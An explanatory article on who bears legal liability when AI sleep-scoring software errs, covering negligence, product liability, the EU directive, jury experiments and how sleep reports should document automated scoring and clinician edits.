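A technologist can be negligent too, for example by reporting that she verified a study she never opened. Mello and Guha describe *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a case against physicians, a technician and a clinic, in which a patient received a lethal dose of morphine because someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump. A patient would normally sue the technologist's employer as well, because it usually has more money and insurance than she does.

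### The hospital or sleep center

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for employees' negligence while doing their jobs. Sachdeva gives the owner of a sleep laboratory as an example. A physician who owns a laboratory may therefore be liable for her technologist's mistake as well as her own.

Many physicians are independent contractors, for whom a hospital isn't normally liable in this way. The patient may then argue ostensible agency, meaning that the hospital led him to believe the physician worked for it. He must still prove that the physician was negligent. *Pennsylvania Superior Court Affirms Dismissal of Medical Negligence Claims* (Price, 2025) describes a case in which the plaintiff's expert mentioned a physician only as a supervisor. The claim against the physician failed, and the claims against the hospital therefore failed too. A sleep center's medical director would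 probably be hard to sue over a study she never saw, unless the patient could point to something she did wrong as director.

A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, which is called corporate negligence. The Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Matthews v. Clarion Hospital* (1999) distinguishes this from medical malpractice. Among other things, Pennsylvania hospitals must take reasonable care to maintain adequate equipment and to adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care. States differ in whether they recognize the doctrine and how far it extends.

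Both duties could apply to scoring software. Mello and Guha cite *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that they were harmed because the hospital had not updated the software on a surgical microscope. A sleep center might face a similar claim if it kept using an old version of its scoring software after the company warned that the version missed hypopneas, or if it changed a detection threshold without testing the change.

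A plaintiff could also challenge the center's choice of software. In a survey by Sleep Review, about 46 percent of respondents used free autoscoring software that came with their recording equipment, and 17 percent paid for dedicated software. Free software isn't necessarily worse, but a center that used a program only because it was already installed would struggle to show that it had chosen carefully. A certificate from the AASM would help, though a test on the center's own recordings would be stronger evidence.

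A center's written policies can become evidence against it. In another case from the Pennsylvania Courts, a hospital went to trial over a heart test on a claim of corporate negligence alone. Its director of cardiology services testified that a cardiologist had to interpret the images, that the hospital could not send out an unsigned report, and that it had to enforce its protocols. Suppose a sleep center requires technologists to page through every recording but schedules ten minutes for each. Together, the policy and schedule would show that the center knew what a proper review involved but hadn't allowed time for one. In HCPLive's *Mitigating AI Legal Risks in Sleep Medicine, With Ramesh Sachdeva, MD, PhD* (2025), Sachdeva first advises learning what policies are in place and complying with them.

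A center can get into legal trouble even if no patient is harmed. Sachdeva describes a False Claims Act case in which the technicians performing sleep studies lacked the proper certification or license. The Act covers fraudulent bills to the federal government, and a center might face a similar accusation if unqualified staff checked the scoring of studies it billed to Medicare.

### The manufacturer

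A patient who sues the software company for product liability may first have to show that software is a product. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to intangible things, and Mello and Guha mention a non-medical case that failed partly on the ground that algorithms aren't products. But in *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's confusing interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, no clear framework has yet emerged for claims against AI developers.

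Next, the patient has to identify the defect, which means showing how and why the software missed his hypopneas, not just that it did. Most states also require proof that the injury was foreseeable and that there was a reasonable, safer alternative design. Identifying the defect is difficult with a neural network because, as Feige and colleagues explain, the rules it has learned are spread across its weights and can't easily be extracted.

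He might have more success challenging a part of the program that people can understand, such as the threshold for marking a hypopnea. If his expert reran the recording with a lower threshold and the missing events appeared, that setting would be a concrete alternative design. The company would reply that the lower threshold adds false events in other patients, so the expert would need to test it on many other recordings.

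A company accused of failing to warn about a defect can raise the learned-intermediary defense. Under this rule, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the physician, who is expected to use them in treating the patient. A company would rely on a warning such as DeepRESP's instruction that a medical professional must verify all output.

However, the defense generally applies to claims about warnings, not to claims that the design was defective, and it requires that the warning was adequate. A general instruction to check the output might not be enough if the company knew that its software consistently missed hypopneas and didn't tell physicians, because they would not have known to search the unmarked parts of the airflow trace.

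The company might also argue that federal law preempts, or overrides, the patient's claim under state law. Mello and Guha write that preemption blocks claims about "certain devices" that the FDA has cleared, but the type of FDA review matters. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state claims over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's full review of safety and effectiveness. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let claims proceed over a device with only 510(k) clearance, the usual route for scoring software. Preemption is therefore generally a weak defense for makers of such software. It could be stronger if a specific FDA requirement for the software conflicted with what the patient says the company should have done.

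### How contracts shift the cost

The party that loses in court may not be the one that finally pays, because an indemnification clause in a contract can require another party to reimburse it for certain losses. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. They also recommend that contracts set minimum insurance requirements, since a promise to pay is worth little if the company that made it goes bankrupt.

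This division is harder to apply when both parties made a mistake. Suppose our patient wins $1 million from the sleep center because the software missed a third of his events and the technologist didn't notice. The center would blame the software, and the company would blame the technologist's review. A contract could avoid this argument by setting each party's share in advance, for example half each, or by specifying the review the center must perform to be reimbursed.

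Contracts can also protect the company. Mello and Guha report that HeartWise's licensing agreement gave physicians final responsibility for decisions, which helped defeat the negligence claim against the company. They think hospitals can negotiate from a strong position because many AI developers are competing for their business. That may be true of a large hospital system, but a small laboratory using free software has little to bargain with. It can at least check whether the license limits what the company would pay or requires the laboratory to cover the company's losses.

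### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes some of the obstacles an American patient would face. It expressly treats software as a product. The patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Scoring software that reached the market earlier will stay under the old directive, from 1985, which doesn't mention software. The new directive originally said after December 9, the date that still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Because the old directive covers only products from before December 9, neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A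 correction in May 2026 fixed this.

A patient who presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For scoring software, this could include test results for the version that scored his study. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful with a neural network. American patients can already demand documents before a trial, so the rules on proof differ more from American law than the rules on disclosure do.

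The court must presume that the software was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose;
- the patient shows that the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the software missed three hours of repeated apneas despite a clear airflow signal, that might count as an obvious malfunction, but reporting an AHI of 14.8 instead of 15.2 would not. The AI Act's high-risk duties could eventually support the presumption about safety rules, but they have been postponed, so for now a patient would have to rely mainly on the EU's medical device law.

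The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. This would help a patient who can't explain why a neural network missed his hypopneas. It would help less when scorers disagree, because it is hard to call software defective if it scored the night as many careful technologists would have. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

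If the software was defective, the manufacturer owes the patient no less because the physician should have caught the error, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the physician or the hospital. A license agreement can't limit the patient's rights against the manufacturer. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

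The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, along with some damage to property and data. A driver who lost his job because of a false diagnosis, but suffered no injury, would probably have to rely on national law. National law also still governs negligence claims against physicians and hospitals. However, a hospital might count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a scoring program, for instance by retraining it on its own patients' data, and then puts it into service.

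## Which is riskier for the clinician: accepting, editing or rejecting the score?

A clinician can face a claim for accepting a wrong score or for changing a correct one. In a hypothetical case, a truck driver who has struggled to stay awake at the wheel sleeps for 6.5 hours in the laboratory. The software marks 30 breathing events, which gives an AHI of 30 ÷ 6.5 = 4.6. The physician counts 40 events on the airflow trace, for an AHI of 6.2. The cut-off for sleep apnea is 5, so the driver has no apnea by the software's count and mild apnea by hers. She can accept the score, edit it by adding ten events, or reject it and have a technologist score the night from scratch.

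The result affects his treatment even at this low level. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for CPAP from an AHI of 5 if the patient has symptoms such as daytime sleepiness, and many private insurers have similar rules. Medicare counts only hypopneas with an oxygen drop of at least 4 percent, so the physician should first check which rule the software applies. If the software uses the 4 percent rule and she has been counting 3 percent drops and arousals, both counts may be correct.

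If they are using the same rule, she doesn't need to be right about all ten events, because adding three to the software's 30 would put the AHI at 5.1. If a panel of careful scorers had an even chance of accepting each of the ten, it would accept at least three about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the panel judges each event separately and keeps all 30 of the software's. Scorers who are strict about one faint hypopnea tend to be strict about the next, so the true chance is probably lower.

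### The driver's case, decision by decision

Sleep scoring has no definitive correct answer, so the software counts as "right" here if most careful scorers would find about 30 events, and "wrong" if they would find about 40.

| Decision | If the software was right | If the software was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept (AHI 4.6) | He correctly learns that he doesn't have apnea, and his doctor looks for another cause. Legal risk is low. | He drives on without treatment. If he crashes, the physician has to explain why she signed a count she disagreed with. |
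| Edit (AHI 6.2) | He may get CPAP he doesn't need, and the real cause of his sleepiness may go unnoticed. He could sue over the false diagnosis. | He gets the right diagnosis and the chance of treatment. Without harm, he has no claim. |
| Reject and rescore | The new scoring probably agrees with the software. It costs the laboratory time but creates little legal risk. | The new scoring probably finds the apnea. The main danger is that he crashes while waiting for it. |

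Accepting the score is riskiest for this physician because she has already seen the ten events. She could defend overlooking them by arguing that they were easy to miss, but not if she saw them, thought they met the criteria and signed anyway. If she looks again and decides that they fall short, her position is much better because she now agrees with the software.

If the physician rejects the score, she gets another opinion, which may not settle anything. If a technologist finds 31 events, the AHI would be 4.8, and she would have three counts, two below the cut-off. A full rescoring makes most sense when she has a reason to distrust the whole night, such as a slipped airflow sensor. Sending the study back repeatedly until someone produced the number she wanted would look bad in court.

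A man who struggles to stay awake at the wheel is dangerous whether his AHI is 4.6 or 6.2. The worst mistake would be to treat 4.6 as proof that he is safe to drive. Telling him not to drive while sleepy and continuing to look for the cause would probably protect him, other road users and the physician more than settling a difference of 1.6 events per hour.

### When the software counts too many

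Suppose the numbers are reversed, so the software marks 40 events and the physician sees 30. The driver's breathing is healthy, and he is sleepy because he gets only five hours in bed between shifts. If the physician accepts the score, the driver gets a diagnosis of mild sleep apnea, a CPAP mask he doesn't need and perhaps a period off work. His hours might never come up. He could then crash from lack of sleep while using CPAP as prescribed.

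If she deletes the ten events and is right, she spares him all this. But if she is wrong and he crashes, his lawyer can show that the software found sleep apnea and she removed it. Deleting events therefore looks riskier for her than adding them. A needless mask usually does a patient far less harm than a crash, and American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so small losses often don't lead to a lawsuit.

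This gives a worried physician a reason to leave doubtful events in the report. The scorers in the Kraft study already added suggested events much more readily than they removed their own. Fear of a lawsuit could strengthen that tendency and harm patients who don't have apnea.

### Why usual care is the safer choice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes eight scenarios in which an AI system recommends a treatment. The scenarios differ in whether the recommendation is standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it.

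In four of the scenarios, the patient gets the right treatment and has no claim. In two others, standard care harms the patient, in one because the physician followed bad advice and in the other because she rejected good advice. She would probably not be liable in either case, since the law generally protects physicians who follow the standard of care.

That leaves two scenarios in which the physician would probably be liable. She could follow the AI's incorrect recommendation of nonstandard care, or reject its correct recommendation of standard care and choose something else. In both cases, the nonstandard treatment exposes her to liability, whether or not the AI recommended it.

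Price and colleagues conclude that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm decisions the physician would have made anyway. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that they see a drawback in this. An AI that is better than physicians will sometimes disagree with them, and a physician worried about liability may reject its advice just when it would help the patient most.

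Their analysis needs some adapting for sleep studies because scoring software reports a measurement, such as an AHI of 4.6, rather than recommending a treatment. The standard of care applies to how clinicians arrive at that number, not to the number itself. They are expected to apply the scoring manual, have a qualified person verify the software's labels, and have a specialist review the raw data.

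A physician who signs the software's score without anyone having checked it is therefore departing from usual care to follow the AI, which is the riskier choice. If she adds ten events because each meets the manual's criteria, she is giving usual care, even if other experts later disagree with some of them. Changing the AHI to 6.2 on a hunch, without identifying any events, also departs from usual care. Price's analysis suggests that how carefully she accepts, edits or rejects the score matters more than which of these she chooses.

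### What changes as automated scoring becomes usual

Usual care can change, but Price and colleagues expect the law to accept reliance on AI as a defense "well before" it holds physicians liable for rejecting AI, according to HealthExec. One reason is that many courts protect a physician who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, even if most of her colleagues practice differently. A sleep physician who still has every sleep study scored by hand is probably safe from liability for that choice for a long time.

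Sara Gerke, one of the three authors, still said in October 2025 that using AI to confirm a decision was the safest approach for now. She told Medical Economics (2025) that jurors may come to see using AI as reasonable even when it departs from the traditional standard.

In sleep medicine, part of this change has already happened, since the AASM's accreditation standards treat verified computer-assisted scoring as normal practice.

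If most laboratories start to check very little of the automated scoring, a quick scan could become the legal standard, because American courts have traditionally judged physicians by what other physicians normally do. Courts in some states now consider what a reasonable physician would do, which gives a jury more room to find a common practice careless.

English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, provided it has a logical basis. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor has no duty to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average. Such a duty would arise only if the system was approved and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer. Even then, she could depart from its advice if she had a reasoned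 clinical explanation.

By this test, few sleep physicians would have to defer to their software. The AASM's certificate is a form of endorsement, but only EnsoSleep has one. The requirement for a clinical explanation is harder to apply, because a physician can compare a marked hypopnea with the trace but usually can't find out why the software left an event unmarked.

Berz also distinguishes systems that improve diagnosis from systems that mainly save time, and considers it riskier to rely on the second kind. Autoscoring is mostly the second kind, since it saves a lot of time but has seldom proved more accurate than human scorers. SOMNUS may be an exception for sleep stages, but that wouldn't help much in the driver's case, because his or her result depends on breathing events.

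In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of AI tools that recommend drugs, one physician said that departing from professional guidelines on a tool's advice would carry the same legal risk as doing so on a colleague's advice. The physician had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor consulted another provider and departed from guidelines. Others in the study wanted to know that their hospital would back them if the AI and the guidelines conflicted. A sleep center could offer similar support by writing down who decides when the physician and the software disagree near a cut-off.

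### How the public judges doctors who follow or reject AI

American juries decide whether a physician acted reasonably, and their judgment may differ from legal theory. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with an online sample chosen to represent American adults. About 2,000 people took part in March 2020, and the analysis covered 1,356 of them. Most of the others were excluded for failing comprehension checks, but including everyone didn't change the main result.

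Each participant read one of four versions of a story based on the Price analysis. In the story, an AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500. Her physician accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, and a higher rating implies less liability.

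Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and do not use lay juries in these cases. The table gives the average ratings. The paper prints one of the physicians' figures as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

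| Dose the physician gave | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In Price's analysis, a physician who gives the standard dose is safe whatever the AI recommended. In 2020, however, the American public rated the standard dose at 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't, a difference of 1.22 points for the same treatment. The AI's recommendation also added 1.22 points to the rating of the nonstandard dose. Choosing the standard dose added only 0.68, so the AI's recommendation affected the ratings nearly twice as much as the choice of dose.

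Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern did hold, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the earlier figure. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the samples may have differed in some other way. Either way, the later result suggests that a physician who overrides an AI faces a smaller penalty than the 2020 figures imply.

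The German physicians were the most lenient, and they rated a physician who accepted the AI's advice about equally highly whichever dose it recommended. They may be a better guide than the public to how medical experts would testify. But they all came from four academic hospitals, and none was cross-examined.

Nearly all the average ratings are above the midpoint of 4, so most groups leaned toward thinking that a reasonable physician could have made the decision. Participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, heard no expert witnesses, did not discuss the case with other jurors, and read about only one kind of illness.

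### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

An experiment in radiology is closer to sleep scoring, because the physician and the AI interpret the same recording. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

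The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that the radiologist had used no AI, that an AI had also missed the problem, or that an AI had found it. Some of those who read about an AI were also told how often it made mistakes. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues that used the brain scan again with 282 new participants. The AI found the bleeding in every version, but in one the radiologist had interpreted the scan once before looking at the AI's result.

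| What participants read about the brain scan | Study | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2025 | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 2025 | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew its error rate | 2025 | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 2025 | nearly 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result | 2026 | 74.7% |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan alone first, then with the AI | 2026 | 52.9% |

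The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but participants sided with the patient about 50% more often when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein calls this a possible "AI penalty" and thinks it may arise because people imagine that AI is always right.

When the radiologist read the scan alone before using the AI, the share of participants siding with the patient fell by about 22 percentage points, to roughly the level without any AI. With 282 participants, the true difference could plausibly be between about 11 and 33 points. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the follow-up, suggests the benefit may come from forming an opinion before using the AI. The study didn't test whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the problem.

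### When jurors learn the error rate

The error rate that participants received when the AI had missed the bleed was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong:

false omission rate = problems missed ÷ (problems missed + patients correctly cleared)

Telling jurors about the AI's low error rate reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. If an AI that rarely misses a bleed missed this one, jurors may conclude that the bleed was hard to see. A high error rate might have the opposite effect, because it would show that the physician had relied on results that were often wrong.

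This could matter a lot for the truck driver. Suppose his clinic used DeepRESP. The FDA summary for version 2.0 implies that about 96 percent of the test patients had an AHI of 5 or more in the reference scoring. Out of 1,000 such patients, the software would miss about 119 with apnea and correctly clear about 27 without it. About 80 percent of the patients it cleared would therefore have apnea (the false omission rate).

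That figure is high mainly because few of the test patients were free of apnea. If half of a clinic's patients had apnea and the software otherwise performed the same, it would miss about 62 people and correctly clear 383, a false omission rate of about 14 percent. The driver's lawyer would want the jury to hear the higher rate, and the physician's lawyer would prefer the lower one. A rate measured in the clinic's own patients would be more relevant, but the clinic may not have measured one.

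### From a brain scan to a sleep study

The driver's original case, in which the software finds too little apnea, resembles the version of the experiment where the AI also missed the bleed. If the physician reviewed the night and honestly agreed with the software, that agreement might help her a little. The experiment doesn't support this conclusion if she saw ten more events and signed anyway, because its radiologist didn't see the bleed.

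In the reverse case, the software marks 40 events, the physician deletes ten, and the driver crashes. This resembles the version with the AI penalty. Jurors who believe the driver had apnea may well judge the physician more harshly than if no software had been involved.

Participants in the radiology experiment knew that the patient had a brain bleed and that the AI had been correct, but in a sleep case the two sides would argue about whether the ten hypopneas existed. The software's score would then be evidence about the driver's disease as well as the physician's care. Disagreeing with the software could therefore be more damaging for the physician, or less damaging if her lawyer showed the jury how often careful scorers disagree.

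The chemotherapy experiments apply less closely to sleep scoring. They involved a fivefold change in the dose of a cancer drug, which is far more drastic than an ordinary professional disagreement over ten faint hypopneas. They also tested whether the physician followed the AI's advice, not how carefully she considered it. In a sleep case, expert testimony about the duty to verify the scoring would probably weaken the protection a physician gets from agreeing with the software, though nobody has tested this.

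### Does ignoring a prompt create liability?

In an episode of the AASM's podcast *Talking Sleep*, a panel from the academy's AI committee discussed whether ignoring AI prompts creates liability. In a sleep laboratory, a prompt might be a suggested arousal, a proposed edit or a stretch of the night that the software colors red.

No rule makes ignoring a prompt automatically negligent, and the patient still has to prove breach and causation. But it is harder for the physician to argue that a problem was easy to overlook when the software flagged it. The radiology experiments suggest that jurors take such warnings seriously.

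Scoring software with a low threshold for flagging arousals can make dozens of false suggestions in a night. A physician who dismissed one after looking at the EEG would have a good defense, and the software's error rate would support it. Her defense would be much weaker if she had stopped opening the suggestions because so many were false. A laboratory that chooses a very sensitive setting therefore needs to give its staff time to review the suggestions.

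### Does the clinician lose either way?

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin argue that assistive AI could increase physicians' liability and emotional strain, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors*. Shefali Patil, one of the researchers, says that AI forces physicians to flawlessly interpret a technology that even its creators can't fully explain.

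The claim is most convincing near a cut-off, where someone can later call either number careless. If the driver crashes after the physician reports 4.6, his lawyer can find an expert who counts 40 events, and if he loses his job after she reports 6.2, his lawyer can find one who counts 30.

Jurors who first blame the software may also shift that blame to the physician. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 199 Americans divided fault in two scenarios involving generative AI. About a third gave some of the blame to the AI system itself. When told that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they often shifted that blame to the person using it or to the victim. The setting and the type of AI differ from those in sleep scoring, and a patient can sue the software's maker. Still, the result suggests that a jury's anger at the software may not help the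 physician.

The physician also can't easily avoid the problem by not using AI. Tinglong Dai modeled how liability affects physicians' decisions and found that they would use AI least when they were uncertain, the opposite of what he had expected, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023). In many sleep laboratories, however, the software scores every study before the physician opens it, so she can't choose to consult it only when she expects it to agree with her.

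A wrong score alone doesn't make the clinician liable. Expert disagreement lets someone criticize whichever score she reports, but it also helps her defend that score, so her risk is smaller than it may seem.

Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk depends on both how likely the patient is to be harmed and how likely the physician is to be held liable for that harm. The experiments measure only the likelihood of liability. In a hypothetical example, a physician who signs the software's scores unchecked harms 20 patients over several years, and half of them win a lawsuit, so she loses ten cases. If careful review reduced the number harmed to eight, and three-quarters of them won because she had disagreed with the software, she would lose six. She would be more likely to lose each case but would lose fewer overall. This advantage disappears if her corrections are no better than the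 software's labels.

An independent review is her best protection, and the follow-up radiology study suggests that jurors give credit for one. Sachdeva similarly told HCPLive that physicians should use their own clinical background and experience when reviewing AI recommendations. But a first reading might protect the physician in court without helping the patient. The radiology study measured only how jurors judged the radiologist, not whether reading the scan first improved accuracy. In the Kraft study, checking the AI's suggestions after a first pass by hand didn't significantly improve the accuracy of arousal counts.

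It also takes time that many physicians don't have. A physician who reads ten studies a day and spends an extra 15 minutes on each needs another two and a half hours. Scoring a whole night by hand took the technologists in Singapore more than an hour, so a full first reading of every study would use up most of the time the software saves.

The review is even slower because the software doesn't show why it left out the driver's ten events. If it displayed the measurement that fell short, the physician could check each event in a few seconds. Instead, she has to find the events in the unmarked trace and measure them herself.

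A center could limit the extra work by rescoring only studies near a cut-off. If a technologist scored the driver's breathing without seeing the software's marks, the physician would have an independent count before deciding between 4.6 and 6.2. If the center allows her only a few minutes per study, she will have to sign without that count.

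## What should the sleep report say about the software's part?

The report needs only a few lines about the software, as long as the center keeps the evidence behind them. If the physician in the truck driver's case adds the ten events and signs an AHI of 6.2, a new doctor may wonder three years later whether the driver still needs CPAP, an auditor may ask who checked the scoring, or a lawyer may ask why the software reported 4.6. They can only work from what the center saved.

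### What a later reader needs

A treating doctor mainly needs to know which hypopnea rule the center used and whether a person checked the scoring. Our first patient's AHI was 14.8 under the 3 percent rule and 11.7 under the 4 percent rule. If his first report used the 3 percent rule and his next laboratory used the 4 percent rule without saying so, his doctor could mistake the difference for an improvement.

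An auditor also needs the name and credentials of whoever verified the scoring. A court needs the unedited automated score as well, because without it nobody can tell which labels a person changed.

The product's name doesn't identify the software precisely enough. Sleep Review's list of products in the AASM's earlier certification pilot includes Philips's Sleepware G3 with two different versions of Somnolyzer, so a report may need version numbers for both the program and the scoring component inside it. AASM records show EnsoSleep 6.26.0 in the pilot and 8.3 in the full program. Even the version may not be enough, since EnsoData describes an algorithm that gradually learns a laboratory's scoring tendencies. The center should also record its software settings and the date it last changed them.

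The AASM accreditation standards require only some of this. The table covers PSG, and the right-hand column is advice, not a rule.

| Item | What the standards require | What a center would be wise to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypopnea rule | The report indicates which option the center used wherever the scoring manual offers a choice (L-21) | Also give the AHI under the other rule if the patient's insurer uses it |
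| Raw signals | The center keeps them for at least five years, or longer if the law says so (S-14) | Check the legal period for children, which is often longer |
| Product, version and settings | No specific rule | Name the product and version in the report and keep a dated copy of the settings |
| Untouched automated score | No specific rule | Keep it as long as the raw signals |
| Reviewer | A qualified person verifies and edits the scoring (L-22) | Name that person and describe what they reviewed |
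| Changed labels and reasons | No specific rule | Keep every change, and explain those that affect the diagnosis |

S-14 covers patient data "including the raw data", which arguably includes the automated score, but it doesn't mention scoring. It excludes video, so a center may delete footage that would show a patient pulling off a sensor. If a sensor failure affected the result, the report should describe it while the video is still available.

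A center that keeps only the raw signals may not be able to recover the software's original score. Running the software again would reproduce that score only if the center still had the old version with the old settings, and after several updates it probably won't. Also storing the original score takes very little space compared with the recording.

### Whether the original score survives

Products differ in how they store their output. According to Innolitics, the sleep-staging program NEAT adds its labels to the recording as a separate file, which makes it fairly easy to keep the automated version beside a corrected one. EnsoData's *AI Scoring* advertises reports that "auto-update with physician edits". This saves retyping, but the new AHI replaces the old one in the report, and a later reader can recover the old one only if the system has stored it elsewhere.

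Neither description settles whether the product logs who changed which label and when. A center can check by having a technologist score a practice recording with the software, change ten labels, save the study, and then try to recover the original labels and a list of the changes. She should repeat the test after the next update. If the original labels cannot be recovered, the center can export the automated scoring before anyone opens a study for editing.

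Federal privacy rules already require health care organizations to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. These records might show that a physician had the study open for four minutes, but not necessarily that she deleted a hypopnea at 2:14 a.m. A center that relies on them alone could have evidence that the review was short but none of what the reviewer did.

### Do logged disagreements help the plaintiff?

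A physician might reasonably worry about keeping such a log. If she deletes ten events and the driver later crashes, his lawyer can use the log to see which events she deleted and when. The radiology experiments suggest that jurors are hard on a physician who missed something the AI had found. She might therefore conclude that the safest record contains only the final number.

Leaving a disagreement with the software out of the report may not hide it. The center has to keep the raw signals for years, so the patient's expert can score the night again, perhaps with the same product. The physician would then have to explain from memory why her count differed. Claiming that she never knew the software's result wouldn't help much. Sachdeva told HCPLive that a panelist speaking for patients at SLEEP 2025 said clinicians are expected to know what their devices report. Deleting a log after a claim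 has begun would be far worse, because a court can penalize a party that destroys evidence.

A reason written at the time is also more believable than one offered after a crash. A note such as "Deleted: airflow fell by about 20 percent, below the required 30" shows that the physician looked at the event and applied the manual, and another expert can check the measurement. Similarly, under the AASM standards, a center that departs from the academy's clinical recommendations for a patient should keep a justification on file.

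Recorded reasons probably protect a careful clinician more than they expose her to liability, although the jury experiments did not test this. They offer little protection to a careless clinician. If all her reports contain the same sentence about a thorough review, but most of her logged reviews lasted two minutes, including that sentence will do her more harm than omitting it would have.

At the rate in the Singapore study, a technologist would change about 111 stage labels in an eight-hour night, more than anyone has time to explain individually. Software with a logging function can record these changes automatically, and the reviewer can write reasons only for those that move the AHI across a cut-off or otherwise affect the diagnosis.

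### Three model entries

These entries describe three possible outcomes for an invented patient who slept for 6.5 hours. The product and the people are also invented.

**Accepted after review**

> ExampleScore 4.2 scored this study with the center's settings of March 3, 2026. Hypopneas required a 3 percent oxygen drop or an arousal. The automated AHI was 14.8 (96 events in 6.5 hours). J. Rivera, RPSGT, compared the scoring with the signals for the whole night, searched the unmarked airflow for missed events, and made no changes. Because the AHI was close to 15, L. Osei, RPSGT, rescored the breathing without seeing the software's marks and found 95 events (AHI 14.6). Dr. M. Chen reviewed the raw data and accepted the automated score.

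RPSGT stands for registered polysomnographic technologist, one of the credentials that L-22 accepts.

**Edited**

> The software, settings and hypopnea rule are as stated above. The software scored 96 events in 6.5 hours, for an AHI of 14.8. J. Rivera, RPSGT, added five hypopneas between 2:10 and 3:05 a.m. In each, airflow fell by at least 30 percent for more than ten seconds and oxygen fell by at least 3 percent. She deleted an apnea at 4:20 a.m. that lasted eight seconds. These edits bring the total to 100 events and the final AHI to 15.4, which changes the result from mild to moderate. Dr. M. Chen checked all six edits on the raw signals and agreed with them. The center has saved the automated scoring and the edit log with the recording.

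**Rejected because of a failed signal**

> The software, settings and hypopnea rule are as above. The automated AHI was 30.9 (201 events in 6.5 hours). It was rejected because both airflow sensors repeatedly lost contact after 1:40 a.m., and the software marked 161 apneas after that time. The chest and abdominal belts and the oxygen level show steady breathing during most of them. J. Rivera, RPSGT, rescored the 3.0 hours of sleep before the failure by hand and found 41 events (13.7 per hour). This figure may not represent the whole night. Dr. M. Chen reviewed the raw data, does not diagnose severity from this study and recommends repeating it.

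The last entry reports the rejected number so that anyone who later finds it in the software's files won't mistake it for a result. An accredited laboratory would also have to log the sensor failure separately, because standard L-15 requires it to analyze the cause of such failures and plan how to prevent them.

### What patients must be told

The most directly relevant state law is Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025. It lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their license, the particular use is legal, and they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also disclose their use of AI to their patients.

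The law doesn't define artificial intelligence, mention sleep studies, or specify when to inform the patient or what wording to use. It might not cover a program that only applied the manual's limits for airflow. But it very probably covers a neural network that produces the AHI used to diagnose sleep apnea, and a center would gain little by arguing otherwise.

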